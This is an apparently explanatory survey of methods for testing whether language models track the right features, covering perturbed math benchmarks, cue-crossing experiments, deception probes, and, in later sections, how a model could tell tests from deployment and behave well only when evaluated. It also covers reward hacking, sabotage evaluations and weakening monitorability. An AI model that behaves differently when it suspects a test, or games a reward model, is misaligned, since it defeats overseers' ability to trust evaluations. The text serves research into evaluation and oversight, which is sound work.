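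Among the networks Tramèr and colleagues tested, those with more protection against small changes disagreed with people more often on these images. The experiment used handwritten digits because no other vision task had networks with strong protection of this kind, so it doesn't measure the size of the problem elsewhere. But the argument applies whenever a small edit can be more important than a large one, which is common in text. Inserting "not" changes a sentence less than a thorough paraphrase, so training a sentiment model to ignore all one-word edits would teach it to ignore negation.

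### MATH-Perturb

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models respond correctly when a small edit to a math problem makes a familiar method fail. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of American high school competition problems. A *simple* edit, such as a changed number, leaves the original solution method valid. A *hard* edit changes the wording only slightly, but the original method no longer works. Both edits change the final answer, so a model that repeats the original answer fails both versions.

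In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and the task is to find the chance that three people picked at random have consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the second must be in the middle. This is true in a third of the cases where the three have consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes had this cause.

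Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, including these six:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Every model scored 5 to 32 percentage points lower on the hard versions than on the originals. A tester who used only simple edits would have concluded that o1-mini was completely robust.

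MetaMath-13B is the clearest case of memorization. The 279 problems came from both the training and held-out parts of MATH. On the training problems, the model's accuracy fell from 32% to 7% after a simple edit. On the held-out problems, it scored 5% before the edit and 8% after.

The drops on the hard versions are more difficult to interpret because the students deliberately made these problems harder. A model might notice the change and still lack the skill to solve the new problem. Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of wrong answers from cases where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, such as applying the old method without checking whether it still fits. Each estimate comes from only 20 errors, so the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

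The models rarely repeated the original problem's answer. For all but three of them, fewer than 10% of the errors on the hard versions matched it. The original problem usually influenced them less directly. One original problem asked for every integer that satisfies an equation, and the hard version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but listed both 10 and 13 instead of only 10.

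Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before asking them to solve an edited version. This helped nearly all the models with the simple versions. On the hard ones, the example let large commercial models correct 24% to 40% of their errors, but misled them into new errors on a similar scale (18% to 40%). The net improvement was less than 5% for most models.

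### Later models

The original problems are now easy for leading models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for the MATH benchmark, stopped adding new models because scores had reached their ceiling, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 96.4%. The hard versions have had less attention. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* lists 56.3% as the best score of February 2026, but it covers research models, and o1-mini had already scored 78.5% a year earlier. Neither score is a good guide to how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

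Similar tests suggest that stability under rewording improved first. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 solved 97.7% of 130 problems and 96.9% of 520 reworded versions. But GPT-5 lost accuracy in *RIDE* (2025), which made competition problems harder. As with *MATH-Perturb*, some of that loss may be due to difficulty alone.

Unanswerable questions avoid this difficulty because the model only needs to notice that something is wrong. In Golsefid's 2026 tests, all four models, including the two that had withstood most of the answer-preserving edits, did poorly on problems with an impossible premise. They usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. But they reliably refused to answer when a problem left out essential information or cited made-up evidence. They may do worse on impossible premises because they can still do the usual calculation, which a missing number would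 prevent. If a class of 20 students contains 25 girls, for example, a model can still subtract and report −5 boys. The four models included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but none of the strongest models of 2026.

A model's response can also depend heavily on the kind of change. *NumPert* (2025) altered numbers in true claims so that a fact-checking model should reject them. In one setting, DeepSeek-R1-32B judged 82% of the original claims correctly. Across six kinds of numerical edit, its accuracy ranged from 23% to 89%. A tester who tried only the easiest edit would have missed most of the over-invariance.

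### Replacing half of the input

Some tasks require a model to compare two texts. In natural language inference, these are a premise and a hypothesis, and the answer is "neutral" if the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it. A model that ignores the premise can still do well if the wording of the hypothesis gives the answer away. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, designed the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test to detect this:

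1. Keep the examples for which the model gives an answer other than "neutral".
2. Replace each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two texts are now almost always unrelated, so the right answer becomes "neutral".
3. Measure how often the model changes its answer.

For example, a model might correctly classify "The other men were shuffled around" as following from "The other men shuffled." If we replace the premise with "The dog barked," the model's answer should change.

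When the premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis, the models that Elazar and colleagues trained changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time on RTE, a small inference dataset. On MNLI, the benchmark from which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns, they did so only 47% to 82% of the time. The model that changed its answers least often therefore kept them in more than half the cases.

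MNLI's hypotheses do contain strong cues, since a model trained on them alone reached 62% accuracy, against 35% for always choosing the most common label. But a model won't necessarily use a cue just because it is in the data. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, models trained on questions alone also did very well, yet models trained on both questions and passages changed their answers at least 97% of the time when Elazar and colleagues mismatched the two.

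A model's accuracy can improve while its attentiveness falls. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the mismatched MNLI pairs. With three sets of examples, this fell to 62%, although its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items improved. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized some of the benchmark, since random new pairings would not have appeared in its training data.

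The test depends on two random texts being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 examples from each dataset by hand and found that the right answer had changed in 92% to 100% of them. They dropped another dataset, SNLI, because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of its mismatched pairs. Its sentences come from image captions, and two captions that mention "a man" may appear to describe the same person.

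Replacing the premise is also a very large edit. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, a model could pass by answering "neutral" whenever the two texts share few words. Adding mismatched pairs to T5-large's training data raised its score from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its MNLI accuracy at 89.3%. The model may have learned to read the premise, or only to recognize unrelated texts. Smaller edits to the premise, such as adding "not", would help show which it learned.

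### Reversed comparison questions

Reversing a comparison barely changes the wording of a question but reverses the right answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that differ in this way. One pair asks whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, but it also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200. In one response to the first question, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. In a response to the second, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

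A model that doesn't know the answer may also contradict itself by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of the same type leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- It did worse on the version whose right answer went against that lean.

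GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length before answering, met them on two pairs (0.04%). Arcuschin and colleagues then collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates. An average of 76% of the pairs they had originally counted still qualified.

A model can have a low rate because it declined to answer, rather than because it answered both questions correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined for lack of information when it had a small allowance for reasoning. With a much larger allowance, it made up reasons for a "yes" or "no" on some of the same questions, and its rate rose slightly. Testers should report refusals separately.

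Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean toward an answer before they start reasoning and then construct a justification, but they acknowledge that different wordings might instead lead a model to recall different facts. Either way, a model that gives the same answer to both questions is not tracking which place is farther south. If a tester had only paraphrased the questions, a model with a strong lean toward "no" could have looked perfectly consistent.

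### When people are less consistent than the model

Sometimes a model *should* change its answer after a harmless rewording. When companies and social scientists use language models to simulate survey respondents, the target variable is what a person would say, and people's answers depend partly on the wording. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on a set of questions about values. People gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models did so 100% of the time. The paper counts this excess stability as an error.

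A model can also answer consistently and still contradict itself. When a personality questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time and Scout about 93%. But the questionnaire also contained opposing statements, which work like a directional test because someone who agrees with one should usually disagree with the other. Scout agreed with both or disagreed with both about 21% of the time, and people did so about 8% of the time. Some of these answers may be reasonable, since a person can be talkative at home and quiet at work. Even so, a researcher who saw only the repeated items would have rated Scout as more reliable than the people it was imitating.

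Another model, Gemma, gave the same probability for every simulated person on 28 of 60 questions about the weather. Those answers would pass any test that changed a respondent's gender or age, but they would be useless for studying how people differ.

### Consistency without competence

Some researchers hope to use consistency to measure ability where nobody can grade the answers. In an experiment described on the forum LessWrong, Oesterheld considered philosophical questions, such as whether insects are conscious. Experts disagree about the answers, but they can often agree that two questions mean the same thing and should get the same answer.

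Oesterheld had 32 models rate critiques of arguments, then rate 398 slightly reworded critiques. The models that were better at judging critiques tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was only 0.38, so differences in consistency accounted for about 14% of the variation in judging errors. Including one extremely inconsistent model reduced the correlation to 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and relatively weak model, was among the most consistent. Oesterheld also tried 116 combinations of prompt and sampling settings with GPT-5 Nano. Settings that made it more consistent tended to make it a better judge, but the correlation was again weak, at 0.24.

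A model can achieve consistency by giving every critique roughly the same rating. To correct for this, Oesterheld divided the effect of rewording by the overall spread of the model's ratings:

inconsistency = average of (x − y)² / variance of the model's ratings across all critiques,

where x and y are the model's average ratings of a critique and its reworded version. Estimates of x and y also vary by chance, so the calculation subtracts the difference that random sampling alone would produce.

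A model whose ratings shift less after a rewording can still have the higher inconsistency. Suppose one model's ratings typically shift by 0.02 after a rewording and have a standard deviation of 0.02 across all the critiques. Its inconsistency is 0.02²/0.02² = 1, so rewording a critique changes its rating about as much as replacing it with a different one. If another model's ratings typically shift by 0.05 but have a standard deviation of 0.25, its inconsistency is 0.05²/0.25² = 0.04.

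The correction has the same purpose as a directional test, since it requires the ratings to vary between critiques as well as stay stable under rewording. But the ratings can vary for the wrong reasons. Oesterheld points out that a model could improve its score by giving many extreme ratings of 0 and 1. A model that rated critiques by their length would also do well, because length barely changes under a slight rewording but can vary greatly between critiques.

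## Separating the target from cues that move with it

A model can pass both an invariance test and a directional test by following a cue that changes whenever the target does. This is how the adjective model in the earlier table of five candidates passed the city swap and the complete rewrite.

### Crossing the target with a cue

A tester can separate a target from a cue by *crossing* them, which means testing every combination of the two, including those that are rare in ordinary data. For example, in a study posted on the forum LessWrong, researchers trained a language model to sort passages into two categories, X and Y. Every training passage in X contained computer code and was in Spanish, and every passage in Y was ordinary prose in English. The model could fit the training data perfectly by learning to recognize either code or Spanish, so testing it on more passages of the same two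 kinds would not show which one it had learned to recognize.

The researchers therefore tested it on the two missing combinations, English code and Spanish prose. Four simple rules fit the training data, and they differ only in these two cells:

| Rule for answering X | Spanish code (trained) | English prose (trained) | English code (new) | Spanish prose (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains code | X | Y | X | Y |
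| Is in Spanish | X | Y | Y | X |
| Contains code and is in Spanish | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Contains code or is in Spanish | X | Y | X | X |

A tester needs both English passages that contain code and Spanish passages that don't. Testing only on English code can't distinguish a model that recognizes code from one that answers X to anything that contains code or is in Spanish. The model in the study sorted the new passages by language, so it could not have found the code in a collection of English documents.

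### Feature strength

The researchers repeated this experiment with 37 two-valued features, such as confident or hedged wording, emotional or neutral tone, and true or false content. They could build all four cells for 663 pairs of features. For each pair, they trained a classifier on two opposite cells and tested it on the other two, then swapped the training and test cells, for a total of 1,326 contests.

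They built the classifiers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two main ways. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the model's weights until it gives the right labels. A *probe* is a small, separate classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal activations, while the model stays unchanged.

To score a contest between features A and B, the researchers looked at the two test cells, where A and B predict different labels. In each cell they calculated the log-odds that the classifier chose A's label over B's, and then took the average:

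D(A, B) = ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂).

A positive score means the classifier follows A. For example, if the odds in favor of A's label are 20 to 1 in one cell and 5 to 1 in the other, the natural logarithms are 3.0 and 1.6, and D is 2.3.

They then gave each feature a single number, its *strength* s, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts the result of a game. To check the idea, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, estimated the strengths from the remaining pairs, and predicted which feature in the omitted pair would win. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. A developer who knew the strengths could therefore often predict which of two correlated features a classifier would learn.

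The language of a passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. One classifier learned from emotional passages that contained lies and neutral passages that were true. The researchers tested it on a neutral passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. It grouped this passage with the neutral, true ones at odds of about 270 to 1.

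Cues that move with the target can mislead a classifier trained to detect bad behavior. If a developer collects examples of sycophancy in which the user is always plainly looking for approval, the classifier may learn to recognize users who want approval and then miss sycophancy toward everyone else.

A feature's strength does not always determine whether a classifier learns it. A fine-tuned classifier learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The average D can also mislead, because a classifier that gives both test cells the same label has one positive and one negative log-odds, which may cancel. About 40% of fine-tuning runs on closely matched features produced a classifier that gave nearly every input the same label, so testers should report each cell separately.

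The researchers also tried to make classifiers learn the weaker feature. When they added a third cell to the training data, labeled by that feature, the classifiers labeled the fourth cell correctly for 69% of pairs. This usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other. Describing the intended feature in the prompt helped in most fine-tuning contests but barely affected the probes.

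These findings are preliminary. AI agents did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right, and thought it more likely than not that at least one of the many conclusions is wrong.

### Honest falsehoods

Crossing can also test an existing detector. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) examined two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. Unlike honest statements, deceptive ones are usually false and tend to occur in dramatic situations, so a probe might detect either cue instead of an intention to deceive.

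Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that led the model to make false statements without trying to fool anyone. In one, the model played a game of "wrong answers only". In another, it was an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses as deceptive in four such settings, which also included sarcasm. In three others, where the model spoke as an alien or had to translate or paraphrase a lie, they flagged fewer than 36%. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of responses and the other 4%.

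A probe that responded only to false content should have reacted similarly to a lie in translation and the same kind of lie in a rehearsal. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes may respond to things including role-play, incorrect facts and text about deception. Their results are good evidence that these two probes do not isolate the intention to deceive, but other probes may do better.

The tests also omit true statements made with intent to deceive. For example, a car seller who knows that the brakes have failed might say, truthfully, that the car passed its inspection last year. A probe could learn to ignore jokes and rehearsals and still miss this kind of deception.

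### Too many cues to cross

Each two-valued cue doubles the number of combinations, so k cues have 2ᵏ combinations. The tester must pair each combination with both values of the target, so ten cues, with 1,024 combinations, need 2,048 cells. The 37 features in the LessWrong study have about 137 billion combinations, so the researchers could only cross them in pairs.

Crossing the target with one cue at a time takes only four cells per cue, but it can miss a model that combines cues. Suppose a sentiment model answers "positive" when a tweet contains at least two of three cues: a positive adjective, an exclamation mark and the word "thanks". The tester crosses the customer's opinion with the adjective and lets the other two cues follow the opinion as they usually do. The model gets all four cells right, because those two cues match the opinion and are enough to determine the answer. It also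 passes when the tester crosses the opinion with either of the other cues. It fails only when at least two cues disagree with the opinion in the same tweet.

One solution is to randomize every cue independently of the opinion. The model in this example would then be right only half the time, and the tester would see this from a modest sample, without testing every combination of cues and opinion. The sample could still miss a rare combination of cues.

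Random assignment and follow-up checks only cover cues that somebody has thought of. If complaints are longer than praise in every cell and nobody thinks about length, a model that counts characters will still give the right answers. The LessWrong researchers matched the length of the test passages and checked that length, topic and paragraph layout did not predict which feature would win. But simple counts of the words in each passage did predict the winner about 67% of the time. The researchers think this is because some features, such as language, have very different vocabularies.

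### What a chimpanzee knows about seeing

Animal psychologists have debated a very similar problem for decades. A low-ranking chimpanzee will often avoid food that a dominant rival has seen. It may be keeping track of what the rival sees, or it may only be reacting to the rival's gaze and posture. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that ordinary experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. A chimpanzee cannot directly access what another animal sees, so it must infer this from observable signs, and an animal that responds to the signs alone will behave in the same way. Philosophers call this the "logical problem".

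Crossing can rule out particular cues. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a test of the "evil eye" hypothesis, a rival explanation in which chimpanzees simply avoid any food that a dominant animal has looked at. Two chimpanzees, a subject and a competitor, took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which held food. Both had watched a person hide one piece, but only the subject had seen where the other went. If the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, it had probably taken the piece it knew about, so the subject should pick the other. If the subject chose first, it had no reason to avoid either piece. Under the evil eye hypothesis, the subject would avoid the piece the competitor had seen, whoever chose first. The chimpanzees avoided that piece when the competitor had already chosen, and the comparison between the two orders ruled out the hypothesis.

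The experiment left other cues in place, such as which way the competitor was facing when the food went into the bucket. A sceptic can always propose a rule based on another cue, and researchers can keep adding controls indefinitely.

### The goggles test

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a "goggles test". An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for their color. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then watches someone else wear one of the pairs. The wearer's posture is the same in both cases, and the animal has never seen how anyone behaves in either pair, so it can't have learned a rule that links color to behavior. If it acts as though only the wearer of the see-through pair can see, it has probably drawn on its own experience with the goggles.

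In the goggles test, the target is what another individual sees. The test indicates this with goggles whose meaning the animal has only just learned and could not have learned as a behavioral cue. Crossing the target with rival cues requires the tester to list those cues, but the goggles remove a whole category of them at once.

Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, review several versions of the test. In one, 18-month-old infants wore either an ordinary blindfold or a trick one that they could see through. Those who had worn the trick blindfold were more likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. Chimpanzees preferred to steal food from under a lid that blocked the experimenter's view, but whether a mask was see-through did not affect how often they followed the wearer's gaze.

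Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the idea with a test of false beliefs. An earlier experiment had found that apes pass such a test when researchers record where the apes look in anticipation, a method developed for infants who cannot yet speak (Bugnyar, 2017, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*). But an ape might pass by expecting people to search wherever an object was when they last faced it, without any idea of what those people believe.

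Kano and colleagues gave two groups of apes different experiences with a new barrier. One group found that they could see through it from close up, although it looked opaque from a distance. The other group found it opaque from any distance. Both groups then watched the same video, in which a person goes behind the barrier while someone else moves an object. If the barrier is opaque, the person doesn't see the move and should search in the old place. The apes that knew the barrier as opaque were more likely to look there in anticipation. The person's behavior can't explain the difference, because every ape saw the same video.

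One remaining objection is that the apes might have learned whether the barrier leaves a clear line between a viewer's eyes and an object, and combined this with a rule they already had, that people search where an object was when they last had a clear line to it. Lonardo and colleagues reply that a barrier is only transparent *to* a viewer in a certain position, so an animal that learns this has at least learned something about seeing. They acknowledge objections but consider tests of this kind the best available. For a tester who only wants to know which variable controls the animal's response, whether the other individual has a clear line to the object is already very close to "what the other individual can see".

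Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs in two experiments and found no evidence in either that dogs use their own experience in this way. In one experiment, the dogs explored two tunnels, one blocked by a transparent screen and the other by an opaque one. They could not see the screens from their starting position. When the experimenter looked into a tunnel toward a bucket at the far end, the dogs were no more likely to follow the gaze if the screen was transparent than if it was opaque.

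Before this test, the researchers checked that the dogs remembered which screen was which. The researchers hid behind the tunnels and made chopping sounds, so that a curious dog would want to look through the transparent screen. In this check, 23 of the 32 dogs that went on to the test went to the correct tunnel first. Without the check, forgetting the screens could have explained a failure in the test.

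A tester could adapt the method to a language model. The tester might explain in the prompt that the airline's regular customers end a tweet with "wex" if they are pleased and "dorp" if they are not, then swap the two meanings in half of the prompts. The tweet, "Flight 212 to Denver this morning. Wex.", would be the same in both versions and contain no ordinary adjectives that reveal sentiment, so the correct label would depend on the explanation. As with the dogs, the tester should first check that the model can report what each word means.

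Passing would show that the model *can* use the customer's opinion when the usual cues are missing, but it might still rely on adjectives in ordinary tweets, where they are easier to use. The model might also treat "wex" as a substitute for "pleased", a word it already associates with positive labels. A similar objection remains to the ape experiment.

### Cues that every item shares

An edit can only reveal a model's dependence on something the edit changes. If every prompt in a test begins with the same instructions, a model might behave well only because of them. Swapping names, rewording questions and crossing cues would not reveal this if the instructions stayed the same. The same is true of anything else that marks every prompt as a test, such as an unusually neat file system or a user who never makes typos.

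Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem. A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action, based on the interaction so far and any other information the system has. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the system in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that respond to information about whether a test is under way.
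- At least two possible policies behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere.

The tests can't distinguish those two policies, because both give every possible result the same probability. A perfect score only narrows the possibilities to the policies that would have achieved it, and repeating the same tests doesn't narrow them further.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. If two policies always agree during the tests, the tests can't separate them. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a policy that behaves well only in tests, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional limit, not as proof that testing is useless. The limit applies even if the system doesn't intend to mislead anyone, because a model that depends on the test's format by accident looks the same during the test as one that uses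 the format to decide when to behave.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the two agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In a simulated deployment where guardrails appeared only half the time, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro wrote both agents' rules, so the simulation shows that the pattern is possible, not that it is common.

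### How different can behavior outside the test be?

A system can behave differently in tests only if it observes something different in them. Santos-Grueiro uses this to limit the size of the difference. Let I be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in a test. I is 0 if the observations give no clue. Let V be the largest difference, between tests and deployment, in the probability of any behavior. If tests and deployment are equally likely beforehand, then

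V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.02 bits, for example, V is at most 0.2, so no behavior can be more than 20 percentage points more common in deployment than in the tests.

By the same reasoning, V is at most 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy with which the best possible detector could tell tests from deployment, given everything the system observes. An accuracy of 60% again gives a limit of 20 points. That limit might be reassuring about common behavior, such as rudeness to customers, but not about rare disasters. Guaranteeing that the rate of a harmful act is higher in deployment by at most one in 10,000 tasks would require the best detector's accuracy to be no more than 50.005%.

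Current models sometimes consider whether they are being tested. A tester can look for this in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may become a less reliable guide. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports signs from its pre-deployment testing that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

Suppose a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of test scenarios. This alone would not show that it can recognize tests, because that also depends on how often it has the same thought during real work. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, someone who used the thought to guess whether a task was a test would be right only 53% of the time, assuming equal numbers of tests and real tasks. If it did so in 5% of real tasks, the guess would be right about 96% of the time. The model also might not act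 on the thought. Even so, given the 96% figure, a tester couldn't assume that the model treated the scenarios as real, so good behavior in them would be weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

### Realistic and varied tests

The usual reply to results like Santos-Grueiro's is that tests can still rule out many of the policies worth worrying about. The lava simulation supports this. The 100,000 runs with guardrails could not distinguish the two agents, but the agent that takes shortcuts would have only about a 4% chance of surviving five runs in the deployment setting, so changing the one thing that had stayed constant was far more informative than adding runs.

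Separating the target from a cue is easy when the tester knows what the cue is, such as guardrails. When the cue is unknown, the tester can make the whole test more like real use, which removes many differences even if the tester can't identify them. AISI did this by building a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework, on which AISI built it.

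AISI's researchers also ran the simulation with summaries of tasks that their staff had given to a real coding agent. A model that becomes suspicious of these tasks is probably reacting to the simulated environment, since the tasks came from real work. If it becomes suspicious only of tasks that the evaluators invented, the tasks themselves are the more likely cause. This again crosses two factors, the task and the environment.

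Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. Because the setting resembles real work, this is better evidence than the same result from an obviously artificial exercise. The result makes it less plausible that the models frequently sabotage this kind of work, but no less plausible that they sabotage it only when they see a cue the simulation lacked.

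Variety also helps because scenarios built independently by testers in several organizations will share fewer accidental features. A model would then need a more general way of recognizing tests to behave well in all of them. Some cues will still appear in every test. For example, testers can't let a model cause real harm, so a capable model might notice that its most dangerous opportunities never have real consequences.

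Records of ordinary use avoid this problem because they are not tests. A developer can compare how often a model cuts corners in real coding sessions and in simulated ones. But real sessions rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect, and they contain few of the dangerous situations testers most want to study.

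## Inferring invariance from data without edited pairs

Some attributes are hard to edit without changing other things. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which scores responses, and they don't want a response to score well just because it is long. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, point out that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50. Shortening it may remove the reasoning that made it good. Testers usually still have thousands of ordinary responses, with their lengths and people's judgments of them.

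### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what the tester would like to establish. Let Z be the attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have existed if Z had been z and nothing else had been different. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

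This is more demanding than passing a city swap, which changes only the city name. X(Dallas) is the tweet the customer would have written had they flown to Dallas, and it might also have a different hashtag or complain about different weather. The tester can run the model on any text, but doesn't have that tweet because the customer never wrote it.

For some attributes, it isn't even clear what the edited input would be. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) ask what would be different about a Black defendant if he were White. He might have grown up in the same neighborhood or in another one, with a different school and job. They know of no established answer.

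Veitch and colleagues write X_Z^⊥ for the part of the input that Z does not affect. A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on this part, meaning f(X) = h(X_Z^⊥) for some function h. This is the earlier form h(M(x)), with X_Z^⊥ in place of the group of linked inputs. If Z is a film's genre, X_Z^⊥ might include the sentence "I wanted my money back" but not the names of comedians.

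Ignoring everything that Z affects can make a model less accurate. Suppose reviewers write "hilarious" only about comedies they enjoyed, and their reviews contain no other clue to their opinion. The word always indicates a favorable review, but a genre-invariant model can't use it, because the same reviewer would not have written it about a drama, so the model has to give every review the same output. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model can lose useful information in this way even when the information would remain reliable in every new setting.

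### What an invariant model must show in ordinary data

Nobody can observe both versions of an input, but Veitch and colleagues prove that the outputs of a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy a form of statistical independence from Z. The form depends on how the data were generated. Let Y be the label.

- **The label causes the text.** The outputs must be independent of Z *given the label*, written f(X) ⟂ Z | Y. Among inputs with the same label, the model gives each output equally often whatever the value of Z.
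- **The text causes the label, and Z is related to the label through a common cause but not through selection.** The outputs must be independent of Z *outright*, written f(X) ⟂ Z.
- **The text causes the label, and Z is related to the label only because of how someone selected the examples.** The outputs must again be independent of Z given the label. This case also requires that, once we know Z, only X_Z^⊥ carries any further information about the label.

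In film reviews, the label causes the text, because a viewer forms an opinion and then writes a review to express it. The model should predict the rating without relying on the film's genre. With helpfulness votes on product reviews, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading the review. The model should predict these votes without relying on whether the review praises or criticizes the product.

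Suppose viewers like 80% of the comedies they review and 40% of the dramas, and a model that makes no use of genre reads their opinions correctly 90% of the time in both genres. It will label 74% of comedy reviews favorable (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), but only 42% of drama reviews. A tester who expected the model's labels to be independent of genre would wrongly conclude that it favors comedies. Among reviews that really are favorable, the model labels the same share favorable in both genres, 90%, as it should.

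For helpfulness, suppose half of positive reviews and half of negative reviews are detailed, and a model predicts "helpful" for exactly the detailed ones. Popular products attract more positive reviews and more readers who vote. As a result, readers find 90% of detailed and 50% of brief positive reviews helpful, compared with 70% of detailed and 10% of brief negative reviews. The model predicts "helpful" for half of each kind, so it satisfies outright independence. But among reviews that readers voted helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 64% of the positive ones and 88% of the negative ones, because many brief positive reviews got their votes through the product's popularity.

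| How often the model predicts "favorable" or "helpful" | Among all reviews | Among reviews with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings: comedies / dramas | 74% / 42% | 90% / 90% |
| Helpfulness: positive / negative reviews | 50% / 50% | 64% / 88% |

Both models are counterfactually invariant, but each fails the check meant for the other. Enforcing the wrong condition would do harm. To make the film model label comedies and dramas favorable equally often, a developer would have to make it apply a stricter standard to comedies or a looser one to dramas, or else make its labels useless.

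### Deciding which condition applies

The direction of causation between text and label is often debatable. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that a writer may have the label in mind while writing, but that an annotator has to read the text to choose the label. The airline tweets could fit either description. A customer's anger causes the tweet, but if someone labeled the tweet after reading it, the text causes the label.

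Wang and colleagues tried both conditions on reward models. In one experiment, they built pairs of responses so that the phrase "Yes, you are right." began the correct, preferred response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. A reward model that gave 1 to every correct response and 0 to every incorrect one would average 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it. Its scores would violate outright independence even though the phrase had no influence on them.

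Their results fit this reasoning. After training with an ordinary reward model, a chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses to 93% of test prompts. Penalizing the reward model for violating outright independence reduced this to 63%, and penalizing it for violating independence separately within the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 20%. But outright independence did better in their test for demographic discrimination, so neither condition is a safe default.

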